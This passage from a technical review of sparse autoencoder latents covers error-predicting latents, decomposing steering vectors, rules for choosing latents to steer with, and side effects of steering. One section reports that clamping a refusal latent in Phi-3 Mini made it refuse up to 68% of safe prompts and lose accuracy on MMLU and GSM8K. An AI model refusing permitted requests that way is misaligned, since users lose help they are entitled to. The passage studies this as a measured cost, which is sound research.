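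Errors in the estimates can also add up when someone intervenes on several latents together. On the Italy prompt, the researchers ablated two sets of ten latents. For both sets, the summed estimates predicted that the log-probability would rise, but it fell, even though the estimates for the two latents in the table were close to the measured effects.

### Latents that predict wrong answers

People also look for latents that fire when a model is about to make a mistake, hoping that suppressing them will prevent it. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested this on two small Gemma 3 models and eight multiple-choice datasets on subjects such as science, medicine and common misconceptions. For each question, they recorded the margin, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the strongest wrong one.

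Classifiers that used up to 1,000 latents at the last token of the prompt separated wrong from right answers with an average AUC of 0.715. But a latent can predict mistakes without causing them. A latent that fires on difficult questions will predict errors, and switching it off will not make the questions easier. If a model does badly when the right answer is D, a latent that responds to the letter D will also predict errors.

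To find such latents, Nourbakhsh and colleagues presented each question in three formats and with its answers in different orders. They scored how much each latent's activation depended on four factors: the letter of the right answer, the format, the order of the answers, and the text's topic or length. They then ranked the latents on each score and flagged a latent as a possible artefact if it was in the top 20% on any of them.

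They applied this screen to an adapted version of HalluSAE, an earlier method that uses latents to detect hallucinations. Its classifiers used 711 latents, and 679 of them (95.5%) exceeded the threshold in every setting where a classifier used them.

The 95.5% of HalluSAE's latents that exceed the threshold aren't necessarily all artefacts. The threshold only compares latents with one another, so it would flag many of them even if none depended strongly on format. If the four scores were independent, 59% of all latents would exceed it in any one setting. HalluSAE's rate is well above that, which suggests that its latents depend on format and content more than most do. HalluSAE's classifiers also had an average AUC of 0.775, only slightly above the 0.761 for classifiers on randomly chosen active latents, and this result is harder to dismiss. Information about mistakes seems to be spread so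 widely that we learn little about a latent from its ability to predict them.

The researchers then intervened on 55 latents that had passed the screen and whose decoder directions lined up with the scores of the answers. On questions where a latent fired strongly, they set it to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. Of the 43,780 interventions, 37 corrected a wrong answer and 45 made a right answer wrong.

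The chosen latents had some influence. When the intervention covered the question or the answer options, they moved the margin by 0.187 on average and corrected 0.19% of wrong answers. Random active latents moved it by 0.146 and corrected 0.06%. But at the last token of the prompt, the chosen latents moved the margin less than random ones did. The direction of the effect also wasn't stable when the researchers changed the format or the order of the answers.

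At the last token, HalluSAE's latents moved the margin by 1.76 on average, about eleven times as much as the screened latents. The comparison is uneven because HalluSAE's latents were active on far more prompts. Despite these larger effects, 3,650 interventions on HalluSAE's latents corrected five answers and spoiled nine. A latent can therefore predict mistakes and strongly influence answers without being useful for correcting those mistakes.

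The experiment changed one latent at a time in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether changing several latents together, or using a larger model, would give better results.

### What steering vectors contain

Another way to approach the question is to take a vector that already steers a model towards a concept and look for the concept's latent in it. If the latent's decoder direction is how the model represents the concept, you would expect a successful steering vector to contain it. You can get such a vector by taking the difference between average activations or, as *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) explains, by using gradients to adjust a vector until it has the desired effect.

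*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) tested this expectation on 950 concepts. Shukla made steering vectors with four methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, decomposed them with SAEs, and checked whether the matching latent was among the top 20. This happened for at most 0.4% of concepts. The rate was not significantly above chance for any of the 20 combinations of method and layer.

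Some of the steering vectors seemed to line up with latents, but mostly with ones for formatting and syntax. The gradient-trained vectors changed the model's behaviour most and were nearly orthogonal to the latents for their concepts. Shukla concludes that successful steering is not evidence that a vector represents the concept.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, argue that an SAE gives misleading results when used to decompose a steering vector, because it was trained on activations. One difference is that steering vectors usually have much smaller norms than activations, so the encoder's biases can outweigh the vector itself.

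The latent from the worked example at the start stays inactive even when the input is exactly its own decoder direction, (0.6, 0.8). Its encoder gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 − 1 = −0.04, which ReLU sets to zero.

Positive biases cause the opposite error. Mayne and colleagues made a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the same Gemma model that Shukla used. When they passed it through an SAE, the two strongest latents fired at 95 and 36. The same latents fired at 89 and 36 for a vector of zeros, so nearly all of the steering vector's apparent content came from the encoder's biases.

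Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve this. Some components are present in the activations for every text, and the SAE learns biases that cancel them. The strongest latent in this test has a bias of about 86, which offsets a large negative component that normal activations share. The steering vector is the difference between two average activations, so it lacks this shared component, but the SAE still adds the bias.

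Another problem is that a steering vector can work partly by reducing something, but an SAE's latents can't have negative values. Of the latents that fired on the prompts used to build the corrigibility vector, 51.2% fired more strongly on the examples without the behaviour, so their coefficients in the vector should be negative. The SAE sets them to zero, and it can also put a different latent in their place. For example, one latent fired mainly on the examples without the behaviour, and another pointed in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.82). The decomposition left out the first and showed the second as active, although the second rarely fired on either kind of prompt.

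These problems weaken Shukla's result about the top 20 latents to the extent that it depends on passing vectors through an encoder. Shukla compared the recovery rates with chance, which guards against false positives but not against missing latents that are present. Building vectors from the decoder directions of known latents, at the same lengths as the steering vectors, would show how many the procedure recovers. If it missed most of those too, the 0.4% figure would be little evidence about steering.

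The near-right angles between the trained vectors and the concept latents are stronger evidence, because you can compute the cosine between a vector and a decoder direction without the encoder, and it can be negative. But a small cosine doesn't prove that the concept is absent. A long vector can still contain a useful amount of it, just as the "short" latent contained a useful amount of "starts with S".

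Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the activations on each pair of examples separately and then subtracting the latents' values. The encoder then receives only normal activations, and the differences can be negative. They had not yet tested this method, and it introduces the SAE's error twice. It also can't help with vectors produced by gradient training, since those vectors are not differences between activations. Even where it works, it describes the examples behind the vector, so a latent could differ strongly between the two sets of examples and have no effect on the output, as with the top-ranked latent in the "Turkish" example. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes another remedy, searching for a sparse combination of latents that keeps the vector's effect on the model.

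A simpler alternative is to add the vector to an activation and pass the sum through the encoder. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) gives two examples. A vector for "music" raised the share of music-related latents from 0% to 14.74%, and one for "service" raised the share of service-related latents from 4.41% to 15.91%. The model's text hardly changed in either case, and it never mentioned music. These examples show that a vector can activate a concept's latents and still fail to steer the model, but two hand-picked cases can't show how common this is.

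A steering vector may also lack the concept's latent because many different vectors work. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that adding perturbations at right angles to a steering vector barely changed its effect. For example, if later layers respond only to the first axis, then (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer equally well, and gradient training might find either one, even though (1, 5) points mostly along the second axis.

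Even a reliable decomposition of a steering vector would not settle whether a latent is a good steering target, because a latent missing from an effective vector might still work for steering. An output score, as in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), directly tests whether steering with the latent works.

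## Which tests find latents that steer well?

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov) defines an output score and an input score. The input score identifies latents that mainly recognise tokens in the model's input.

### Input and output scores

Both scores start from a latent's top tokens, which Arad and colleagues find with the logit lens. This method treats the latent's decoder direction as if it were the model's final activation and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The top tokens are the 20 with the highest scores.

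For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 texts on which the latent fires strongly and record the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these recorded tokens that are also top tokens:

S_in = (recorded tokens that are top tokens) / (all recorded tokens)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent's value by ten times the largest activation of any latent at that point. They then find the top token that the model ranks highest as its next token. If this token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

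P = (1 − r/V) · p

S_out = P with steering − P without steering

In practice, the rank barely affects the output score. A token with a probability of 0.01 can't rank lower than 100th, so in Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens the first factor is at least 0.9996. On a neutral prompt, P without steering is close to zero, so the score is roughly the highest probability the steered model gives to any of the latent's top tokens.

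Computing the output score takes one forward pass, or about six seconds per latent on one A40 graphics card. The input score takes almost no computation, because Neuronpedia already stores the activating texts. The output score measures the effect of a strong intervention, though only on one token after one prompt, whereas intervention attribution estimates an effect from the gradient.

One latent in layer 8 shows why the two scores can disagree. Its five top tokens are all spellings of "primary", and it fires on that word, so its input score is 0.82. Its output score is 0.000005. Steering with it at low and medium strengths had no visible effect on a sentence beginning "She saw a". At a high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over. Steering seems to have worked like inserting "primary" into the input, so the model predicted a word that often follows it.

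A latent in layer 22 has the opposite profile, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens are forms of "hair". At a well-chosen steering strength, the model continued the same opening with a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. At a higher strength, it only repeated "hair".

The researchers scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and latents in between scored low on both. A few latents scored high on both, but they often promoted words associated with the concept rather than words for the concept itself. For example, steering with a "contact" latent made the model write about "lenses".

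### Filtering by output score

Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score predicts how well a latent steers. They steered with each latent on 50 short openings and counted how many of the latent's top tokens appeared in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. For each latent, they chose the steering strength that best balanced this count against the text's coherence.

The average count across all latents was 0.5 to 0.6. Removing the roughly 60% of latents with an output score below 0.01 raised the average by about 0.4, and raising the threshold to 0.9 brought it to 1.1 to 1.4. Removing latents at random made no significant difference. Some of the gain comes from keeping a larger share of latents from later layers, where the average was already about 0.8 without a filter. But filtering also raised the average within those layers to 1.1 to 1.4.

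This test is partly circular, since the output score and the count both use the latent's top tokens. Neither checks whether those tokens match the latent's label, so a latent labelled "biological weapons" could pass by promoting the names of universities. The score also works better for concepts with characteristic words than for concepts such as politeness or deception, which a model can express in almost any vocabulary.

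### AxBench

A more independent test starts from the concept the user wants. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 Neuronpedia labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and tried to make each model include the labelled concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0. For example, a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge scores 0 overall if it ignores the instruction.

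Each concept had ten instructions. The researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. They also tested detection of the same concepts on separate texts, some of which used a related word in a different sense. The table gives averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
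| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

To steer by prompting, the researchers had another language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put it before the user's instruction. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means makes a steering vector by subtracting one average activation from another.

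Prompting steered best, and even a simple difference in means steered better than the latents. At detecting concepts, latents chosen by label did worse than a classifier that only counts words, which had an AUC of 0.914. When about 1% of the texts contained the concept, these latents had an F1 of 0.24 to 0.32, depending on the layer, while linear probes scored 0.68 to 0.73.

The table also shows that detection performance is a poor guide to steering performance. Using 144 labelled texts to pick the latent that best detected each concept raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents.

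Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain some of the SAEs' poor results, because Neuronpedia's labels often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But the benchmark favours SAEs in one way, because every concept came from the label of an existing latent, and a user's concept may not have a matching latent.

### Does filtering close the gap?

Arad and colleagues applied their filter to AxBench's concepts in Gemma-2-9B:

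| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They report that filtering improves steering two to three times, but they compare their filtered results with AxBench's published scores for the same layers, 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered scores were already much higher than AxBench's. They used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions, matched to whether the concept concerned text, mathematics or code. In their own setup, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31.

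The same differences affect the comparison with other methods, whose scores come from AxBench. In layer 31, the filtered latents scored higher than ReFT-r1 (0.401) but lower than LoRA (0.580), and in layer 20 they scored lower than both. Prompting scored about 1.07 in each layer.

A filtered average also covers only the concepts whose latents passed, while the other methods' averages cover all 500. Suppose the latents for 40 out of 100 concepts score 0.5 and the other 60 score 0.1, for an average of 0.26. A filter that keeps exactly the 40 good latents raises the reported average to 0.5 without improving any latent, and it leaves 60 concepts without a latent.

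### Choosing the label to fit the latent

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) claim in the full title of *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". Their main change was to replace Neuronpedia's labels with tags people gave to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law.

They first measured the share of a post's tokens on which a latent fired. If the share exceeded a threshold between 5% and 95%, they counted the latent as detecting the tag's topic. For each pair of a latent and a tag, they then calculated

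F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c · FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, at whichever threshold gave the best result. The factor c adjusts the score as if every tag appeared on one post in 1,000. For a tag that actually appears on 1% of posts, c is about 10, so each false alarm counts about ten times. This makes scores for common and rare tags comparable, and it favours latents that fire on many tokens of a post when its topic is present.

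They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs for each forum. They tuned this procedure on layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B and seven of the forums, and held out layer 17 and the other four forums for testing.

With labels from several forums, steering scores were about the same as LoRA's published score and well above the published scores for difference in means and linear probes. But Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun those methods on the new labels, which may be easier to steer towards. "Baseball" is a simpler request than a typical Neuronpedia label, and prompting also improved with the new labels.

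Prompting still scored higher overall. On the concept rating alone, the gap between prompting and latents mostly closed, so prompting's overall lead came largely from fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call their work a partial rebuttal, and describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

They also chose the steering strength separately for each pair. They present this as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept. A repeat of the test with 100 random latents and those latents' Neuronpedia labels gave results close to AxBench's. The improvement therefore more likely came from the choice of latents and labels than from the steering procedure.

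Removing the output score filter lowered performance only modestly, and the selected latents steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing latents by detection did not help, possibly because AxBench fixed the concept and used the best latent available for it, however poor the match. Jørgensen and Hansen searched across all latents and tags and kept only the clearest matches. Their results are good evidence that some latents both detect and control a topic, but their method may not find a latent for the topic a user has in mind.

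### Interpretability and token confidence

If interpretable latents steered better, a user could choose an SAE by its automated interpretability score. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether they do on 90 SAEs, covering three models, five kinds of SAE and six levels of L0. They measured interpretability with SAEBench and steering with AxBench's method, using 100 latents from each SAE.

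The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with an L0 of about 50. Among those with an L0 of 520 or 820, it was slightly negative, though not clearly different from zero. These figures compare averages for whole SAEs, so they are weaker evidence about whether an interpretable latent steers better than other latents in the same SAE.

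Wang and colleagues then proposed choosing latents by their effect on token confidence, which is

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k) / k

where p₁ to p_k are the probabilities of the k likeliest next tokens. They calculate C with and without steering and prefer the latents that change it most, in either direction. This requires one steered and one unsteered forward pass, and no list of expected tokens.

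The paper describes a lower C as greater confidence, but C can also rise when the model becomes more certain. For example, C is 0.69 if two tokens share all the probability equally, and 2.31 if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. This error does not affect the selection, which uses only the size of the change in C.

The rule beat the output score on all three models:

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
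|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the gains calculated from the means in the table are smaller, at 41%, 37% and 13%. Wang and colleagues also divided the latents into tiers by the size of the change, tested each tier for steering, and kept the best one for each SAE. This selection could account for part of the advantage.

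Surprisingly, the rule works even though it doesn't check which tokens steering promotes. A latent that makes the model write nonsense could pass. Perhaps many latents steer badly because they barely affect the output, in which case filtering by any measure of the size of their effect would remove them. The rule still doesn't show whether a latent promotes the right concept.

The paper's further claim that interpretability stops mattering after selection goes beyond its evidence. The −0.07 correlation is between an SAE's interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved its steering. If selection improved every SAE by the same percentage, interpretability would be unrelated to the improvement, but the SAEs that steered better before selection would still steer better afterward.

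### Describing what activates a latent and what it causes

The rules above reduce a latent's effect to a number. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model agent called DAFI to describe the effect in words. For each latent, the agent writes separate descriptions of what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are related. It tests the descriptions, runs further experiments when one fails, and revises them for up to ten rounds.

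The agent tests the first description with texts that should activate the latent and similar texts that shouldn't. It tests the second by increasing the latent's value in texts where the latent already fires and recording which tokens become more or less likely. Using these texts avoids a weakness of the output score, which is measured for every latent after the same neutral words.

Liu and colleagues applied this to 250 latents from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. For 215 of them, both the activation and the output descriptions passed their tests. The two descriptions had the same meaning for only 29.3% of these latents. In 63.7% they differed but had a recognisable connection, and in the remaining 7% the researchers could not establish one:

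| What activates the latent | What it promotes | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" | same concept |
| Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" | related |
| Currencies | "Somalia", "Iraqi", "Mexican" | related |
| "Progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" | none established |

A user who wanted more talk of progress might therefore get British English. A language model helped sort the latents into these groups, so the exact percentages depend on its classifications, which the researchers reviewed.

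A language model read DAFI's descriptions and scores and judged whether each latent would work for steering toward its AxBench concept. The researchers compared this selection method with selection by output score on 500 concepts in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. For each method, they plotted the average steering score of the retained latents against the share of latents retained. A good method keeps the average high as it retains more latents, so they compared the areas under the curves.

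DAFI's area was 30.5% larger than the output score's and 23.2% larger than the area with no filter, so the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. Liu and colleagues say that this doesn't disprove the gains on Gemma-2-9B, since the model, judge, instructions and rule for choosing the strength were all different. In Gemma-2-2B, strengths of three or more times the latent's maximum activation mostly made the model repeat tokens.

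Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that the output score helped on Gemma-2-2B too. They used SAEs they had trained themselves at layer 12, and they compared one selected subset of latents rather than the whole curve. The output score might identify a small group of good latents while ranking the rest badly, but the experiments don't test this directly.

DAFI also requires much more computation. In the tests on Gemma-2-2B, the agent used about 758,000 language-model tokens per latent. At that rate, describing 500 latents would take nearly 380 million tokens, so DAFI is more practical for a few candidates than for an entire SAE.

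### Neighbouring latents

Feature splitting can leave a concept without any single latent that steers well. Researchers often respond by steering with many latents together, choosing those whose activations differ most between examples with and without the desired behaviour. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, argue that this misses latents that point in a useful direction but whose activations differ less.

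On Gemma-2-2B, they steered with between 100 and 1,500 latents and found that adding more soon stopped helping and sometimes made the results worse. They also built 32 sets of 100 latents, each combining the 50 highest-ranked with 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100. A few of these results could be luck, but they suggest that the ranking does not find the best set.

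The proposed method, NIFS, goes down the ranking and adds each latent to a core set. It also selects that latent's neighbours, which are the latents with the most similar decoder directions, if they are in a larger pool of highly ranked latents. It stops when it has the required number. NIFS multiplies each neighbour's contribution by its highest cosine similarity to any core latent, so a neighbour with a cosine of 0.6 keeps 60% of its usual strength.

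Liu, Wang and Zou added this step to four existing selection rules and tested them on two models and three tasks: resolving conflicts between the prompt and the model's own knowledge, changing sentiment, and reducing toxicity. The success rate rose in all 24 combinations of rule, model and task, but by an average of only 1.4 percentage points. Fluency stayed about the same.

Steering with the enlarged sets also beat the ordinary difference in means in five of the six model-task combinations. This is a better result for SAEs than AxBench's, but it concerns sets of latents selected from labelled examples and doesn't show that any one latent would work alone.

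### Using an SAE to clean a steering vector

Another method computes a steering vector in the ordinary way and uses the SAE only to remove irrelevant parts of the activations beforehand. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare examples that have a concept with examples that lack it. They keep the k latents whose average values differ most between the two groups and set the rest to zero. They decode the result, add back the SAE's reconstruction error, and compute the steering vector from these cleaned activations, using either a difference in means or a linear probe.

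For the difference in means, this amounts to subtracting the contributions of the discarded latents. If v is the original vector, the cleaned one is

v′ = v − Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)dᵢ

where the sum covers the discarded latents, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are latent i's average values on the two groups. The method therefore keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, including any part of the concept that has no latent.

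The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on six concepts, such as refusal and sycophancy, with 50 prompts each. The success rate is the increase in the share of answers that show the desired behaviour. Averaged over the six concepts, the rates were:

| Latents kept | Difference in means | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| 1,000 | 23.3% | 13.7% |
| 2,000 | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| 5,000 | 19.0% | 16.3% |
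| 10,000 | 23.0% | 12.3% |

Zhao and colleagues report a more favourable result because they compare the uncleaned vector with the vector cleaned at the best k for each concept. With any fixed k, cleaning made the probe worse on average. It usually helped the difference in means, but those gains come from a few answers per concept, since each of the 50 prompts changes a concept's success rate by two percentage points.

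### What each rule needs and leaves out

| Rule | What it needs | What it measures | Concepts left without a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | existing labels | nothing about steering | none, but many latents steer poorly |
| Detection on labelled texts | labelled texts for each concept | how well the latent detects the concept | none, but many latents steer poorly |
| Topic tags | a large tagged collection | match between latent and tag | all those outside the 50 best pairs per forum |
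| Output score | one forward pass per latent | probability of the latent's top tokens | about 60% of latents fail at 0.01 |
| Token confidence | a steered and an unsteered pass | size of the change in the next-token probabilities | depends on the cutoff |
| Two-sided description | about 758,000 tokens per latent | causes and effects, in words | depends on the cutoff |
| Neighbours | examples with and without the behaviour | activation differences and similar directions | none, because it returns a set |
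| Cleaned vector | examples with and without the behaviour | activation differences | none, because it returns a vector |

The 60% figure is an average over all layers of two models, and a user who looks only at later layers should lose fewer latents. But a concept often has only one latent with a suitable label. If that latent fails, the user can look in a later layer or another SAE, but otherwise has to use one of the last two methods or a prompt.

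The topic-tag method is the most selective. From an SAE with about 131,000 latents, it keeps at most 550 pairs across the 11 forums. That gives a researcher enough examples of latents that control a topic, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular topic may not find a latent for it.

Only the two-sided description directly compares a latent's effect with the concept the user asked for. A user who has the output score can make a quicker comparison by reading the 20 top tokens. If those tokens are names of universities, the latent is a poor choice for steering towards biological weapons, even if its output score is 0.9.

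## What else changes when a latent is steered, and can it be predicted?

Steering a latent can produce the intended concept but also make the model worse at arithmetic or shift its answers on another subject. Unintended changes like these, whether in outputs or in other latents, are called collateral changes. An output score can't reveal them because it covers only the latent's own top tokens.

### Loss of unrelated abilities

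The first systematic measurements date from late 2024, when Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* tested 29 latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. The latents concerned social biases and political views, and the researchers steered with each one at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. To the researchers' surprise, the range was the same for all 29 latents.

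O'Brien and colleagues had less room to work with when they tried to make a small model, Phi-3 Mini, refuse more harmful requests. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for latents that fired while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They clamped the candidates one at a time and kept the latent that raised refusals most consistently. The model's answers mostly began to change at clamp values above 10, so they tested 10 and 12:

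| | Refuses unsafe prompts | Refuses safe prompts | MMLU | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt urging caution | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping the latent to 10 raised refusals on this dataset by 32 percentage points for unsafe prompts and 35 for safe ones. The safe prompts were hard cases, since many imitate the style of jailbreaks. The losses on MMLU and GSM8K are harder to explain, because the model refused none of the benchmark questions but answered more of them incorrectly. O'Brien's poster of the same title reports the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

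Clamping moves an activation furthest where the latent is inactive, which presumably includes most of a maths problem. That may be why clamping a refusal latent damages arithmetic. If so, it would help to steer only on prompts that need it, for example by changing one latent only when another is active, as Anthropic suggests. The user would then need a reliable detector as well as a good steering target.

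*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which compares three ways to steer towards honesty and compassion, supports this explanation, although it does not seem to use SAE latents. When steering towards honesty, one method, StTP, preserved a Qwen model's general abilities but reduced a Llama model's. In Llama, the activations on neutral text lay near or below the boundary between honest and dishonest activations, so the method presumably shifted activations even on text that had nothing to do with honesty. Another method, SwFC, lowered scores on all three general benchmarks at the strengths chosen for use.

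More recent work on SAEs has also found a cost in larger models. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a request such as "be funny", picks several latents and sets their values. They applied 14 such requests to two Llama models while the models answered 171 MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each answer showed the requested behaviour and how coherent it was, both out of 5:

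| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B | No request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the request. In the 8B model, accuracy was 60.8% when Auto Steer made the answers concise and 24.7% when it made them educational, about the level of guessing on four-choice questions. Part of the drop comes from answers that did not mark a final choice, which Sprejer and colleagues counted as wrong.

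The experiment doesn't establish the paper's claim that the trade-off between control and ability is fundamental. It tested only the strengths that Auto Steer selected, and weaker steering might have reduced ability less. Auto Steer also changes several latents at once, so these figures don't show how much damage steering any one of them would do.

### Effects on other concepts

Steering can change what a model says about a related subject without changing its scores on benchmarks of general ability. Anthropic looked for such changes within the steering range from −5 to 5, where MMLU accuracy was stable. Across this range, a latent labelled as awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A latent for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the latent for immigration raised it by only 3.9%. The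 abortion latent did not appear to fire on texts about immigration, so reading its activating examples would not have revealed this effect.

Some broad effects of steering were desirable. Steering either of two latents, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of the test. The multiple-perspectives latent did so without reducing accuracy on the bias questions.

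These results are noisy estimates, based on ten sampled answers per question. It is also unclear whether the latents themselves cause the side effects. People's views on abortion and immigration are often correlated, and a model that has learned this correlation might change its answers on both topics under any steering method. In a limited check, Anthropic found that prompting had side effects comparable to those of steering latents.

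In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested concepts that have no such association. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings," each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The grammar let them set how often two properties, such as science and positive sentiment, occurred together. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for about 383,000 of these sentences.

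As detectors, the latents looked well separated. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many latents. To test steering, the researchers used gradients to find the latent with the most influence on each value of a concept, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its maximum. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how the probability of every value had changed. The selectivity of a latent is

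selectivity = |change for the target value| / sum of |changes for the values of other concepts|

with changes measured in log-probability. For eleven of the twelve combinations of model, SAE type and training data, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33. If about eight other values enter the sum, a selectivity of 0.25 means that each of them moved, on average, about half as much as the target. A few latents were much more selective, with scores above 1.

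Increasing the correlation between two properties in the SAE's training data, up to 0.9, hardly changed the results. The language models can't fully explain the results either, because a separate probe for each concept performed at chance on the other concepts. A linear classifier can therefore separate the models' representations of the four concepts, but steering one latent still changed several of them.

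When Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents together, the effect on the target was very close to the sum of the two separate effects (R² of 0.93 to 1.00). Someone who has measured each latent's side effects separately may therefore be able to predict the side effects of steering with both. The experiment measured effects with probes on short artificial sentences, so it is weaker evidence about the text a steered model writes.

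### Why a push along one direction moves other latents

The latent in the worked example has decoder direction d = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a second ReLU latent has encoder direction (0, 1) and bias −2. On the activation (2, 1), its score before the ReLU is 1 − 2 = −1, so it outputs 0. Steering by 5 along d moves the activation to (5, 5), and the second latent now fires at 5 − 2 = 3, even though it wasn't the target. Its encoder direction has a dot product of 0.8 with d, so steering raised its score by 5 × 0.8 = 4.

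Steering one SAE latent unavoidably shifts the scores of others, because an SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions and their directions can't all be at right angles. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Adding a steering vector of length 100 therefore shifts an unrelated latent's score by about 2, assuming its encoder direction has length 1. That is often too little to make the latent fire. But some latents have directions that are much closer together, partly because absorption adds a general concept's direction to the decoder directions of more specific latents.

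The same reasoning extends to later layers. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, writes the value of a later latent j as a function φⱼ of the activation h where the push is applied. For a small push of strength α along d, the change in that value is approximately

Δuⱼ ≈ α ∇φⱼ(h) · d

where ∇φⱼ(h) is the gradient of φⱼ. Collateral change is therefore widespread when d lies partly along the gradients of many later latents. This is intervention attribution with another latent's value as the output. It also explains why effects vary between prompts, since the gradient depends on h.

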